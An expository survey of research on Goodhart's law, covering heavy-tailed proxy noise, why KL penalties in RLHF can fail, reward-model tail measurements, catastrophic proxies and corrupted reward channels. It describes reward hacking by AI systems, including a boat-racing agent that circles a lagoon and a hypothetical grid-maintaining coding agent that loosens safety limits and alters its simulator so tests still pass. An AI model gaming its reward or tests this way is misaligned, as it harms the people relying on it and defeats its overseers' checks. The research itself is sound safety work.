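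The mistake here is to compare a proposal's raw score with the current version's as if both had the same prior. Selecting among the proposals does no harm, since they are all equally bad. If proposals have an average true effect of −1, and both their true effects and the independent noise have a standard deviation of 1, shrinkage would set the threshold for accepting a change at a measured gain of 1.

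In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current version. Some exploratory runs got worse without any real improvement, but this did not recur in the pre-registered runs, whose design and hypotheses they had fixed in advance. Over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on shrinkage did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher.

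## How tails decide whether more selection helps

When the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, tighter selection always gives a better option on average, but this can fail with other kinds of noise. The relevant quantity is E[G | M ≥ m], the average goal value among options whose proxy score is at least m, as m rises without limit.

### The same schools under two kinds of noise

Suppose pupils learn six months' worth of material a year in half of all schools and eight months' worth in the other half, so the average across all schools is seven. A school's test score is its learning plus noise, and the noise has the same distribution in both kinds of school. In one version the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2 months. In the other it is never negative and follows a power law, exceeding x months with probability 1/(1 + x)³. The power-law noise has the smaller standard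 deviation, 0.87 months.

| Score threshold | Average learning, normal noise | Average learning, power-law noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 8 | 7.52 | 7.93 |
| 10 | 7.75 | 7.64 |
| 15 | 7.97 | 7.32 |
| 20 | 8.00 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 8.00 | 7.03 |

At a threshold of 20, an eight-month school needs 12 months of luck to pass and a six-month school needs 14. Under normal noise, 12 months of luck is about 770 times as common as 14, so nearly every school that passes is a good one. Under the power law, it is only 1.5 times as common, and at a threshold of 100 the ratio falls to 1.07. Selection under the power law works best at a threshold of 8, which keeps about half of all schools.

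### When the goal returns to its base average

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, prove a general version of the right-hand column. Let G and ξ be independent, and suppose that

- G has a finite average;
- ξ is subexponential, meaning that P(ξ₁ + ξ₂ > x)/P(ξ > x) approaches 2 for two independent draws ξ₁ and ξ₂, so that a large sum almost always comes from one large draw;
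- the goal's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor: mᵖP(G > m)/P(ξ > m) approaches 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[G | M ≥ m] approaches E[G], the average with no selection. Being subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. Power laws and log-normal distributions are subexponential, as are distributions whose tails shrink like e^(−xᵃ) with a between 0 and 1.

The proof groups the options that pass by their goal value, using a cutoff h that grows very slowly with m. Options with goal values below −h are rare and need an even larger discrepancy to pass. Options with goal values between −h and h all pass with almost the same probability, because the tail of ξ is so flat near m, and their distribution therefore keeps its original shape. Options with goal values between h and m − h pass only if their discrepancy is also fairly large, and under these tails that combination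 is much rarer than one extreme discrepancy. Options with goal values near m or above are valuable, but the third condition makes them too rare to affect the average.

More selection can still help when the discrepancy ξ has a heavier tail than the goal G. Suppose P(G > m) falls as m^(−2.5) and P(ξ > m) as m^(−2). Of the options that score above a threshold m, only a fraction of about 1/√m owe their score to the goal, but each of those is worth roughly m or more, so the expected goal value grows like √m. At a threshold of 10,000, about 99% of the options that pass do so because of the discrepancy, but the average goal value across all that pass is still high, on the order of 100.

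Thomas and Kwa's result for light tails needs fewer assumptions. If P(ξ > m + 1)/P(ξ > m) approaches 0, as it does for normal or bounded noise, and G has a finite average but no upper limit, then E[G | M > m] rises without limit. For any level c, an option with G below c passes only if its discrepancy is above m − c, while for an option with G above c + 1, a discrepancy of m − c − 1 is enough. As m grows, the first condition becomes vanishingly unlikely relative to the second, so almost all the options that pass have G above c, however high c is.

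### Why independent noise cannot make selection harmful

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the base average "catastrophic Goodhart", but the average never drops below it. With independent noise, an option with goal g passes with probability p(g) = P(ξ ≥ m − g). This probability cannot fall as g rises, because a better option needs less luck. The average among options that pass is

E[G | M ≥ m] = E[G p(G)] / E[p(G)] = E[G] + Cov(G, p(G)) / P(M ≥ m)

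The covariance of G and p(G) cannot be negative. If G and G′ are two independent draws, the product (G − G′)(p(G) − p(G′)) is never negative, because both factors have the same sign or one is zero. The average of this product is twice the covariance. So the expected goal is at least E[G] at every threshold, whatever the tails.

The same argument covers any rule that multiplies base probabilities by a weight that depends only on the score and never falls as the score rises. That includes best-of-n sampling with continuous scores and the Boltzmann optimizer, as long as the averages exist. If a ministry whose scores have power-law noise raises its threshold past the best value, it loses what selection had gained, but it does no worse than picking schools at random. That can still be a bad result when the base distribution is bad or selection costs a lot. Selection can do worse than no selection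 only if the discrepancy depends on the goal.

### Rates under independence

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several independent cases and also follow the correlation between goal and proxy among the top scorers. The exponential distribution, on the border between light and heavy tails, gives the simplest answer. Let G be uniform between 0 and 1, and let ξ be exponential with average 1/λ. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the expected goal stops moving and stays at

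E[G | M ≥ m] = e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ

For λ = 10 this is 0.90, and for λ = 1 it is 0.58. When an exponential variable passes a threshold, it exceeds it by 1/λ on average, however high the threshold is. Good and bad options that pass therefore exceed the threshold by the same amount on average, and the correlation among them is exactly zero.

When both parts are normal, with standard deviations of 1 for the goal and ε for the discrepancy, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction α of options shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). With ε = 1, the correlation is 0.71 over all options and still about 0.2 in the top millionth.

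A power-law discrepancy makes the correlation negative. In the school example, a six-month school that passes a threshold of 20 exceeds it by 7.5 months on average, and an eight-month school by 6.5. The weaker school needs more luck to pass, and under a power law, the more luck a school needs, the further it tends to overshoot. For a uniform goal and a discrepancy whose density falls as x^(−β), El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation returns to zero from below in proportion to α^(1/(β−1)), while the expected goal returns to ½. With a threshold of m, the expected goal exceeds its base average by about (β − 1)Var(G)/m, so doubling the threshold halves the remaining gain.

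If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on how the two exponents compare. If the goal has the heavier tail, it dominates the top scores and the correlation approaches 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation becomes negative whenever the discrepancy has the heavier tail, but the constant in their formula has the sign this requires only if the exponents differ by more than one. The goal can also start to fall only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, where the discrepancy's standard deviation is 256 times smaller than the goal's, this happens when selection keeps about one option in four million.

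In their numerical calculations with log-normal noise and a uniform goal, the expected goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They caution that the calculation may be unreliable. Even if it is right, the second rise must be temporary. Log-normal noise is subexponential, so by Thomas and Kwa's theorem the expected value of a bounded goal returns to its original average as selection gets stronger.

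### Weak, strong and benign

Papers on these results define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers, calling it weak Goodhart when the correlation is near zero and strong when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the expected value of the goal, which stays below some level short of its maximum in the weak case and falls to its minimum in the strong case. It approaches its maximum in the benign case and also in a case they call "no Goodhart", where the correlation does not fade.

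| Goal and discrepancy (independent) | Expected goal under extreme selection | Label by correlation (2024) | Label by expected goal (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform goal, exponential discrepancy | Settles above the base average | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform goal, power-law discrepancy | Returns to the base average | Strong | Weak |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also uses "benign" in another sense, for a goal with a heavier tail than the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions would class a power-law goal of that kind as no Goodhart. A report of "strong Goodhart" therefore does not establish that optimization made anyone worse off.

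### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting on a proxy can do unlimited harm when its discrepancy from the goal G depends on G, even if the proxy is unbiased at every value of G. In their construction, −G is exponentially distributed, so G is at most 0 and averages −1 before selection. The discrepancy has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value g, but its tail is heavier for worse options. Its density falls as a power law with exponent 4 + 1/(1 − g), which is 5 for the best options and approaches 4 for the worst. Very high proxy scores therefore come disproportionately from bad options, and the expected goal goes to minus infinity as selection gets stricter.

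Terrible options are exponentially rare and their tails are only slightly heavier, so the expected goal falls slowly, roughly like √(ln m). At a threshold a million times the scale of the noise, it would still be only around −3 or −4.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study two specific forms of dependence, or couplings. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. Then

E[G | M > m] ~ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

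where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. The correlation among those options fades as (a + c)√(a + b + 2c)/(m√(ab − c²)). They assume a > b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so the goal rises without limit. Without that assumption it need not. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor in front of m is −0.25, and stronger selection makes the goal ever worse. But this proxy was bad from the start: a + c is the covariance of goal and proxy, so the two are negatively correlated over ordinary options too. Under joint normality, a proxy with a positive correlation never turns harmful.

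Their other coupling does turn harmful. The goal is exponential with average 1, and the discrepancy is at least η, with

P(ξ > x | G) = exp(−G((x/η)^(b−1) − 1))

Here b is a shape parameter greater than 2, not a variance. Options with a low goal tend to have large discrepancies. Averaged over all options, P(ξ > x) = (η/x)^(b−1), a power law. High scores come almost entirely from the discrepancy, which averages about m(b − 1)/(b − 2) above the threshold, and the expected goal vanishes:

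E[G | M > m] ~ (η/m)^(b−1)

The goal falls faster when b is larger, even though a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 100, the formula gives 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.00000001 for b = 5. Majka and El-Mhamdi explain that a discrepancy of a given size is stronger evidence of a low goal when the tail is lighter.

The comparison changes when the amount of selection is equal, because a score of 100 is far rarer when b = 5 and takes more optimization to reach. If selection keeps the top 1% in both cases, the expected goal is about 0.13 for b = 3 and 5.2 for b = 5, so the lighter tail is much better. Under extreme selection the difference disappears, and keeping a top fraction α gives an expected goal of about α for either value of b. In the normal coupling, too, the comparison depends on what is held fixed. A negative covariance gives more of the goal per point of proxy score, but at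 a fixed top fraction the expected goal depends only on the goal's spread and its original correlation with the proxy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence between the goal and the noise does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Their proof covers only the jointly normal case, and an example from Kwa and colleagues shows that the conclusion does not hold in general. Let the goal be standard normal. Options with a goal between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a variance of 4, and the proxy measures all other options perfectly. As selection gets stronger, the highest scores go mostly to the noisy options, because the options with goals above 1 have no noise to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it is 1, because light-tailed noise still favours the best of the noisy group. With either limit, measuring the best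 options more accurately makes selection worse, since the expected goal would rise without limit if every option had the same noise.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns to predict human ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the language model close to its starting distribution Q, the objective includes a penalty:

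E[M] − β D(P‖Q)

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when proxy scores are heavy-tailed under Q. If the scores have a finite average under Q, then for any target L and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with an average score above L and D(P‖Q) < ε.

The construction gives all scores above some high level t a total probability of c/t. Each of them is worth more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

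(c/t) × log(1/Q(M > t))

The penalty shrinks to zero as t rises if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than any multiple of t. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the penalty stays constant.

Suppose the score M satisfies Q(M > t) = 1/t² for t above 1, so its average is 2. Moving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 raises the average to 22, with a KL divergence from Q of 0.08 nats. Moving one part in 100,000 to scores above a million also raises it to 22, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 nats could raise the average by at most 0.4.

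Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only slightly when the KL divergence is small. A policy can therefore have a very high proxy score while its expected goal barely changes. These results do not require independence. They also apply to language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because for any distribution over complete answers, there is a policy that produces it.

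The theorem proves that such policies exist, but a training run may not find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which might let the goal grow too. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so its scores are bounded and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. For such a model, the theorem suggests what would happen if scores followed a heavy tail up to very large values.

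With light tails and independence, the penalty works well, and there is a short way to see why. The best policy under the penalty is exponential reweighting with k = 1/β. Its weights split into a factor for the goal and a factor for the discrepancy, e^(kM) = e^(kG) × e^(kξ), so the two stay independent after reweighting and

E_P[G] = E_Q[G e^(kG)] / E_Q[e^(kG)]

The expected goal no longer depends on the discrepancy, and as the penalty weakens it rises towards the goal's highest value, or without limit if there is none. Kwa and colleagues state this for all light-tailed G and ξ, but it requires the averages of e^(kG) and e^(kξ) to be finite for every k, and for exponential tails they are not. For a heavy-tailed ξ, the average of e^(kξ) is infinite for every positive k, so the reweighted distribution does not exist.

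Heavy tails also break Russo and Zou's bound on selection bias, which requires sub-Gaussian noise. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers n independent scores with P(ξ > x) = e^(−√x). A selector takes the highest score with probability 1/log n and otherwise picks at random. The bias is the selector's average score minus that of a random pick. It grows without limit as n increases, even though the mutual information between the choice and the scores stays bounded. With a million options, the information is 0.74 nats and the bias is about 15 points. With 10¹² options, the figures are 0.84 nats and 29 points.

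Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect because it can make no option more than n times as likely. If the tail shrinks like e^(−x^θ), Zhang and colleagues show that the average proxy score grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). For such tails, Rényi and chi-squared penalties also keep the average proxy score bounded at a fixed divergence, because they penalise large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. Bounding the proxy score does not by itself protect the goal, since with independent, heavy-tailed noise, the goal's average under best-of-n still falls back towards its base value as n grows.

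### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 2 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores, and Starling's scores for the Llama texts, looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are an unrealistic starting policy. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points for 13.35 nats, far less per nat than ordinary selection gains.

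Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed. If such errors are independent of the goal, the goal should keep rising with more selection, but it fell in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reward-model errors depend on the quality of the answer, though they allow that other reward models or a better search might reveal heavy tails.

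Later measurements mostly agree about ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted a normal curve to the top 20% of scores in nine further cases, using a newer reward model on competition mathematics. The fit was good in all nine, although the rest of each distribution was skewed and often had several peaks. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found a longer tail on the low side than on the high side.

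A sample of this size contains little information about much rarer scores. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit the standard statistical model for values beyond a high threshold or check whether their estimates were stable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report a range from light to heavy tails across 500 prompts, but they use the words differently. Their scores have a fixed maximum, and by "heavy" they mean that many answers score close to it.

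Optimization can also produce tails that do not appear in ordinary sampling. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, under a KL penalty, to find token sequences that fool a reward model. The scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the rating from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. In another experiment, they deliberately made the tail heavier by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the rating from a stronger reward model again rose and then collapsed.

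That transformation leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it would not affect best-of-n. The tail of a reward model's scores is therefore most informative about training methods that respond to the size of the rewards. The result of selecting by rank depends on how good the answers are at each position in the ranking.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines this using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance, and this difference predicted when best-of-n would start to deteriorate. Selection can make results worse even when scores are normally distributed, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of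 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers scoring above 1, 66% are correct. This falls to 50% above a score of 3, the same as with no selection, and to less than 1% above 6.

The outcome also depends on which model writes the answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested 13 reward models, including Eurus-RM-7B. With that reward model, best-of-n performance at n = 32 was 0.011 below its peak for answers from Llama 3 8B and 0.178 below its peak for answers from Claude 3 Haiku to the same programming problems. The study's measure of how the top scores behave also had opposite signs for the two sets of answers.

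## Accurate proxies with bad maxima (extremal Goodhart)

In extremal Goodhart, a proxy is accurate for almost every option but gives its highest score to a terrible one. In the example with the altered answer sheets, the test score equals actual learning at 99 schools in 100, and exact maximization picks the one school where it doesn't. A few errors are enough if they occur where the proxy score is highest, and they need not be noisy or heavy-tailed.

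### Two ways a good fit can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplified formula that fits ordinary options well but omits terms that become important at the extremes. For example, a machine-learning system might fit a straight line because the curvature is too small to notice in its data.

Suppose h hours of homework a week add h − h³/100 months of learning, and a ministry has data only from schools that set up to two hours. The proxy M = h is accurate to within 0.08 months at all of these schools. If schools can set up to 12 hours, the proxy is highest at 12, where pupils lose 5.3 months of learning. The best amount is about 5.8 hours, which adds 3.8 months.

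In the second form, a change of regime, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Wind speed depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a formula that is exactly right below the boundary can be wrong above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model is

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

If y is less than x, the goal drops by x − y as the score passes a, then rises point for point with the score again. An optimizer that could raise the score without limit would eventually make up the loss. The goal is lower at the maximum score than at a only if the score is capped below a + (x − y).

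More data from ordinary options can help with model insufficiency. With enough precise measurements, the ministry could detect the cubic term even among schools that set two hours or less. But no amount of data from honest schools would reveal how little children learn at a school that alters its answer sheets.

### Accuracy everywhere

One kind of accuracy does make the maximum safe. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the goal for every option. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the one that is truly best. Then

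G(a) ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ G(b) − 2ε

so maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε, however the optimizer gets there.

The limit must hold for every option, so a single unexamined option can break the guarantee. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming such a limit but decided against it because all their motivating examples violated it. In one, an AI trained on a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but it lost every race.

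Designers can check a proxy on a sample of options to estimate how often it is wrong. Cross and colleagues ask how rare these errors must be for the option with the highest proxy score to be safe.

### One wrong state in a finite world

The first model has a finite set X of possible states of the world. The goal and the proxy each give every state a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). Researchers accept a proxy if it disagrees with the goal on at most a fraction β of the states.

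A proxy is catastrophic if the goal's expected value falls to its lowest value over all states in X as optimization strength grows without bound. This must happen for every optimizer that meets the earlier definition and every base distribution that doesn't rule out any state. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the same limit for their strong Goodhart's law.

If the states differ in value and none is perfect (worth 1), a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. One such proxy matches the goal everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores as 1. That state is the proxy's only maximum, so every optimizer ends up there. If β is below 1/|X|, only the goal itself passes the test.

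Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches. Each switch sends one train straight or makes it turn. Turning delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash. The last three columns below show how often a Boltzmann optimizer with weight k chooses each setting if it starts from equal probabilities.

| Setting | Goal | Proxy | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
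| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| **Average goal** | | | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

One wrong setting out of four is a large share, and a quick inspection would find it. But the number of settings doubles with every switch. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy that is right about more than 99.9999% of them can still be catastrophic.

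Perfect states, meaning those worth 1, make the goal more robust. If there are P of them and the goal takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β ≥ (P + 1)/|X|. Suppose sending both trains straight is worth 1 instead of 0.9. Raising the crash's score to 1 then only creates a tie, and some optimizers would choose the perfect setting. A catastrophic proxy must also lower the perfect setting's score, so it must be wrong about two of the four settings.

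A proxy that is not catastrophic by this definition can still cause a crash. Suppose half of the million settings are perfect and the proxy wrongly gives a score of 1 to one setting that crashes the trains. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities would eventually choose that setting about once in 524,000 choices. An exact maximizer that breaks ties in favor of that setting would choose it every time.

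### A spike that sampling misses

In the second model, each state is a point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, whose n coordinates could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The goal and the proxy are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. Researchers draw states from a sampling distribution and accept a proxy if it differs from the goal by more than α with probability less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every goal and all α and β between 0 and 1, a catastrophic proxy passes this test.

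They construct the proxy from the goal in four steps:

1. Raise all values below a small number λ to λ, and lower all values above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. If λ is at most α/2, no value changes by more than α/2.
2. At a state where the goal is 0, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
3. At some other state, add a narrow spike that falls to 0, so that the proxy still covers the full range.
4. Narrow both spikes until a sampled state lands in either with probability less than β.

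After the first step, the tip of the rising spike is the only state with a score of 1, so every optimizer ends up near it.

For example, let the states be the numbers from 0 to 1, sampled uniformly, with G(x) = x, α = 0.05, β = 0.001 and λ = 0.025. The rising spike is at x = 0 and the falling one at x = 0.5, and each extends 0.0003 from its centre. Together they cover 0.0009 of the interval, so a thousand random checks would miss both about 40% of the time. The average error over all states is also about 0.0009, but the proxy is highest at x = 0, which is the worst state. A low average error on the sampling distribution therefore does not guarantee a small loss after optimization.

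The spikes have to be steep, so limiting how steep the functions can be might rule them out. Suppose neither function changes by more than L per unit of distance. The gap between them then changes by at most 2L per unit, so a gap of 1 at the worst state implies a gap of more than α everywhere within a distance of (1 − α)/(2L). With L = 2 and α = 0.05, that distance is 0.24. On a line, this region covers at least 24% of the states, and even a rough test would detect it. In a ten-dimensional cube, a ball of this radius fills only about 1.5 millionths of the volume, or about a thousandth of that if its centre is in a corner. Smoothness therefore rules out catastrophic proxies in principle, but the number of samples needed to use it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

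The theorem also assumes that the sampling distribution has a density, so no single state has a positive probability. Researchers who knew the worst state could always check it and exclude a complete catastrophe. But Cross and colleagues point out that proxies leading to outcomes arbitrarily close to the worst would still pass a test of that state alone.

A penalty for moving away from the base distribution changes which errors matter. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) compares two exponentially reweighted policies with the same weight k: P_G, which uses the goal, and P_M, which uses the proxy. Its coverage coefficient is the average of P_G(x)/P_M(x) over options drawn from P_G. For a single question or situation, this is at most

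(E[e^(k|G − M − b|)])²

The average is again over options drawn from P_G, and b is whatever constant makes the bound smallest, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Each error is therefore weighted by how often the goal's policy would choose that option, but its effect on the bound grows exponentially with its size. In the railway example with k = 10, the goal's policy would crash the trains about once in 9,000 choices. The error on that setting still makes each of the other three settings 3.4 times less likely under the proxy's policy than under the goal's. With k = 50, it makes them about 150 times less likely.

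### The information that a safe objective must contain

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but their theorems do not describe how a typical imperfect proxy would perform. Marklund and colleagues study average performance. In their model, the goal, the proxy and the environment are all random. The goal gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1, and a very capable agent knows the environment and maximizes the proxy exactly.

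They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest expected goal score of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected goal score that results when an agent knows the environment but maximizes a reward function unrelated to it or to the goal. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

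Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which may lie anywhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the goal score when the agent maximizes the best unrelated reward function, and Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is not negative. This notion of catastrophe is milder than that of Cross and colleagues, since the outcome need not be the worst possible. The definition requires V₀ to be at least V̄ + σ̄/2. The theorem assumes this gap, which the robot example makes plausible.

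A more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the software still passes. Causing a major blackout takes skill, because if the agent did nothing, the utility would carry on as before, and random changes to the code would probably never get past review.

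The main theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy must contain about the goal:

I(G; M) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

I(G; M) is the mutual information between goal and proxy, and it is at most the length of any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy. D(u ‖ v) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities u and v. An agent that knows the environment could bring about each outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this probability over environments gives one number per outcome, and the attainability p is the largest of these numbers.

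The theorem has four conditions:

- The expected goal score, when the agent maximizes the proxy, is at least V†.
- Given the goal, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. This holds if the designer fixes the proxy before anyone learns how the environment works.
- The goal is independent of what is achievable in the environment.
- The goal scores of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

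A simple case helps explain the factor 1/p. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. The outcomes are divided into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. For the choice to be safe half the time, about half of the 1,000 groups must have a safe outcome at the top. An uninformed proxy would put a safe outcome at the top of only 1% of them. Raising that figure to 50% takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 2.33 bits per group, or 2,330 bits in total. The total is large because the proxy has to work across many groups, although the agent will choose from only one.

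The bound grows in proportion to 1/p, but only logarithmically as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. With V† = 0.5, the KL factor is 9 bits if V̄ + σ̄/2 is 10⁻⁶ and 165 bits if it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With a KL factor of 9 bits and an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is about 1.1 gigabytes, which is large but feasible.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is the size of a complete description of an outcome, and the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe one. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be around 2^(−16 trillion). That might be realistic if almost every detail of an outcome had to be right independently of the others, but not if most details were irrelevant.

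The fourth condition is also demanding, because nothing learned about one outcome applies to any other. A second theorem relaxes it by letting outcomes belong to known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same goal score, and the scores of different groups are independent. The bound is the same, except that p is now the attainability of a whole group.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much. In a deterministic environment, similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together, in which case a group is no easier to reach than any of its members. But an enormous number of outcomes have the grid running for a year without a blackout, and a capable agent could probably reach one of them in almost any environment. If the attainability of such a group were 0.9, the bound in the simple case would be 2.6 bits instead of 2,330. The argument that the required information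 is prohibitive therefore depends on how finely a designer must divide outcomes before those in the same group are about equally good.

### When a weak optimizer does better

A proxy with far too little information can still be useful to a limited agent. Marklund and colleagues model such an agent with the Boltzmann rule, starting from an equal mixture of the best uninformed policies. They prove that for any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy with at most that much information and some positive weight k give an expected goal score above V₀. The agent is then both safe and useful by their definitions, since V₀ is at least as high as the safety threshold. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

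The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in actual performance, since otherwise choosing among them would make no difference. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the goal plus independent normal noise. As k rises from zero, the expected goal initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance of the goal across the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive k must increase the expected goal.

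The result does not apply to every proxy. In the railway example, goal and proxy have a slightly negative covariance across the four settings, so even the weakest optimization lowers the expected goal. Where the result does apply, the gain can be small. For the schools with altered answer sheets, the covariance is positive, but a Boltzmann optimizer can raise average learning only from 7.11 to 7.12 months, at a k of about 0.04. Stronger optimization soon lowers it below the 7.11 months expected without optimization.

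In practice, developers limit capability by penalizing departures from a base policy or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on what the agent learns about the environment. These limits also reduce what the agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues consider it more promising to keep updating the proxy while the agent acts, which would violate the condition that the designer fixes the proxy in advance.

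### Corrupted rewards and second opinions

Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent could avoid bad maxima by distrusting its proxy. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that may be corrupt. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure the agent's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the environment would.

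Without any restriction on the corruption, it does not help an agent to know that its rewards may be false. Every possible environment has a mirror image in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r, and the corruption can make the observed rewards the same in both. The agent then behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues deduce that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the other way round.

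The next theorem assumes a much easier problem. At most two states are corrupt, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. High rewards are also common, with at least half of the states that might be corrupt having a true reward of ½ or more, and similar conditions at other levels. In some classes of environments that meet these conditions, an agent that maximizes observed reward has a worst-case regret close to the maximum, and so does an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes the expected true reward. For example, with 100 states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret of both agents is 0.99 per step.

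The second agent fails because, after exploring, it settles on one state. Another environment in the class produces the same observations, but there that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has a reward of 1. This requires only two corrupt states.

The agent can avoid this problem if it receives information about a state while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Suppose at most q states give false readings, and the agent can learn the reward of each state either from a location known to be reliable or from more than 2q locations. With q = 2, five locations are enough, since at least three of them must give the correct answer and the agent can take a majority vote. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. If the agent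 maximizes expected true reward, its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only when it is in that state, so the condition holds only if nothing is corrupt. Stories about good and bad behaviour could satisfy it, because a story can describe any state and the agent can hear it in many places. Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could also satisfy it. Watching a person act is less reliable because their actions mostly give information about nearby states.

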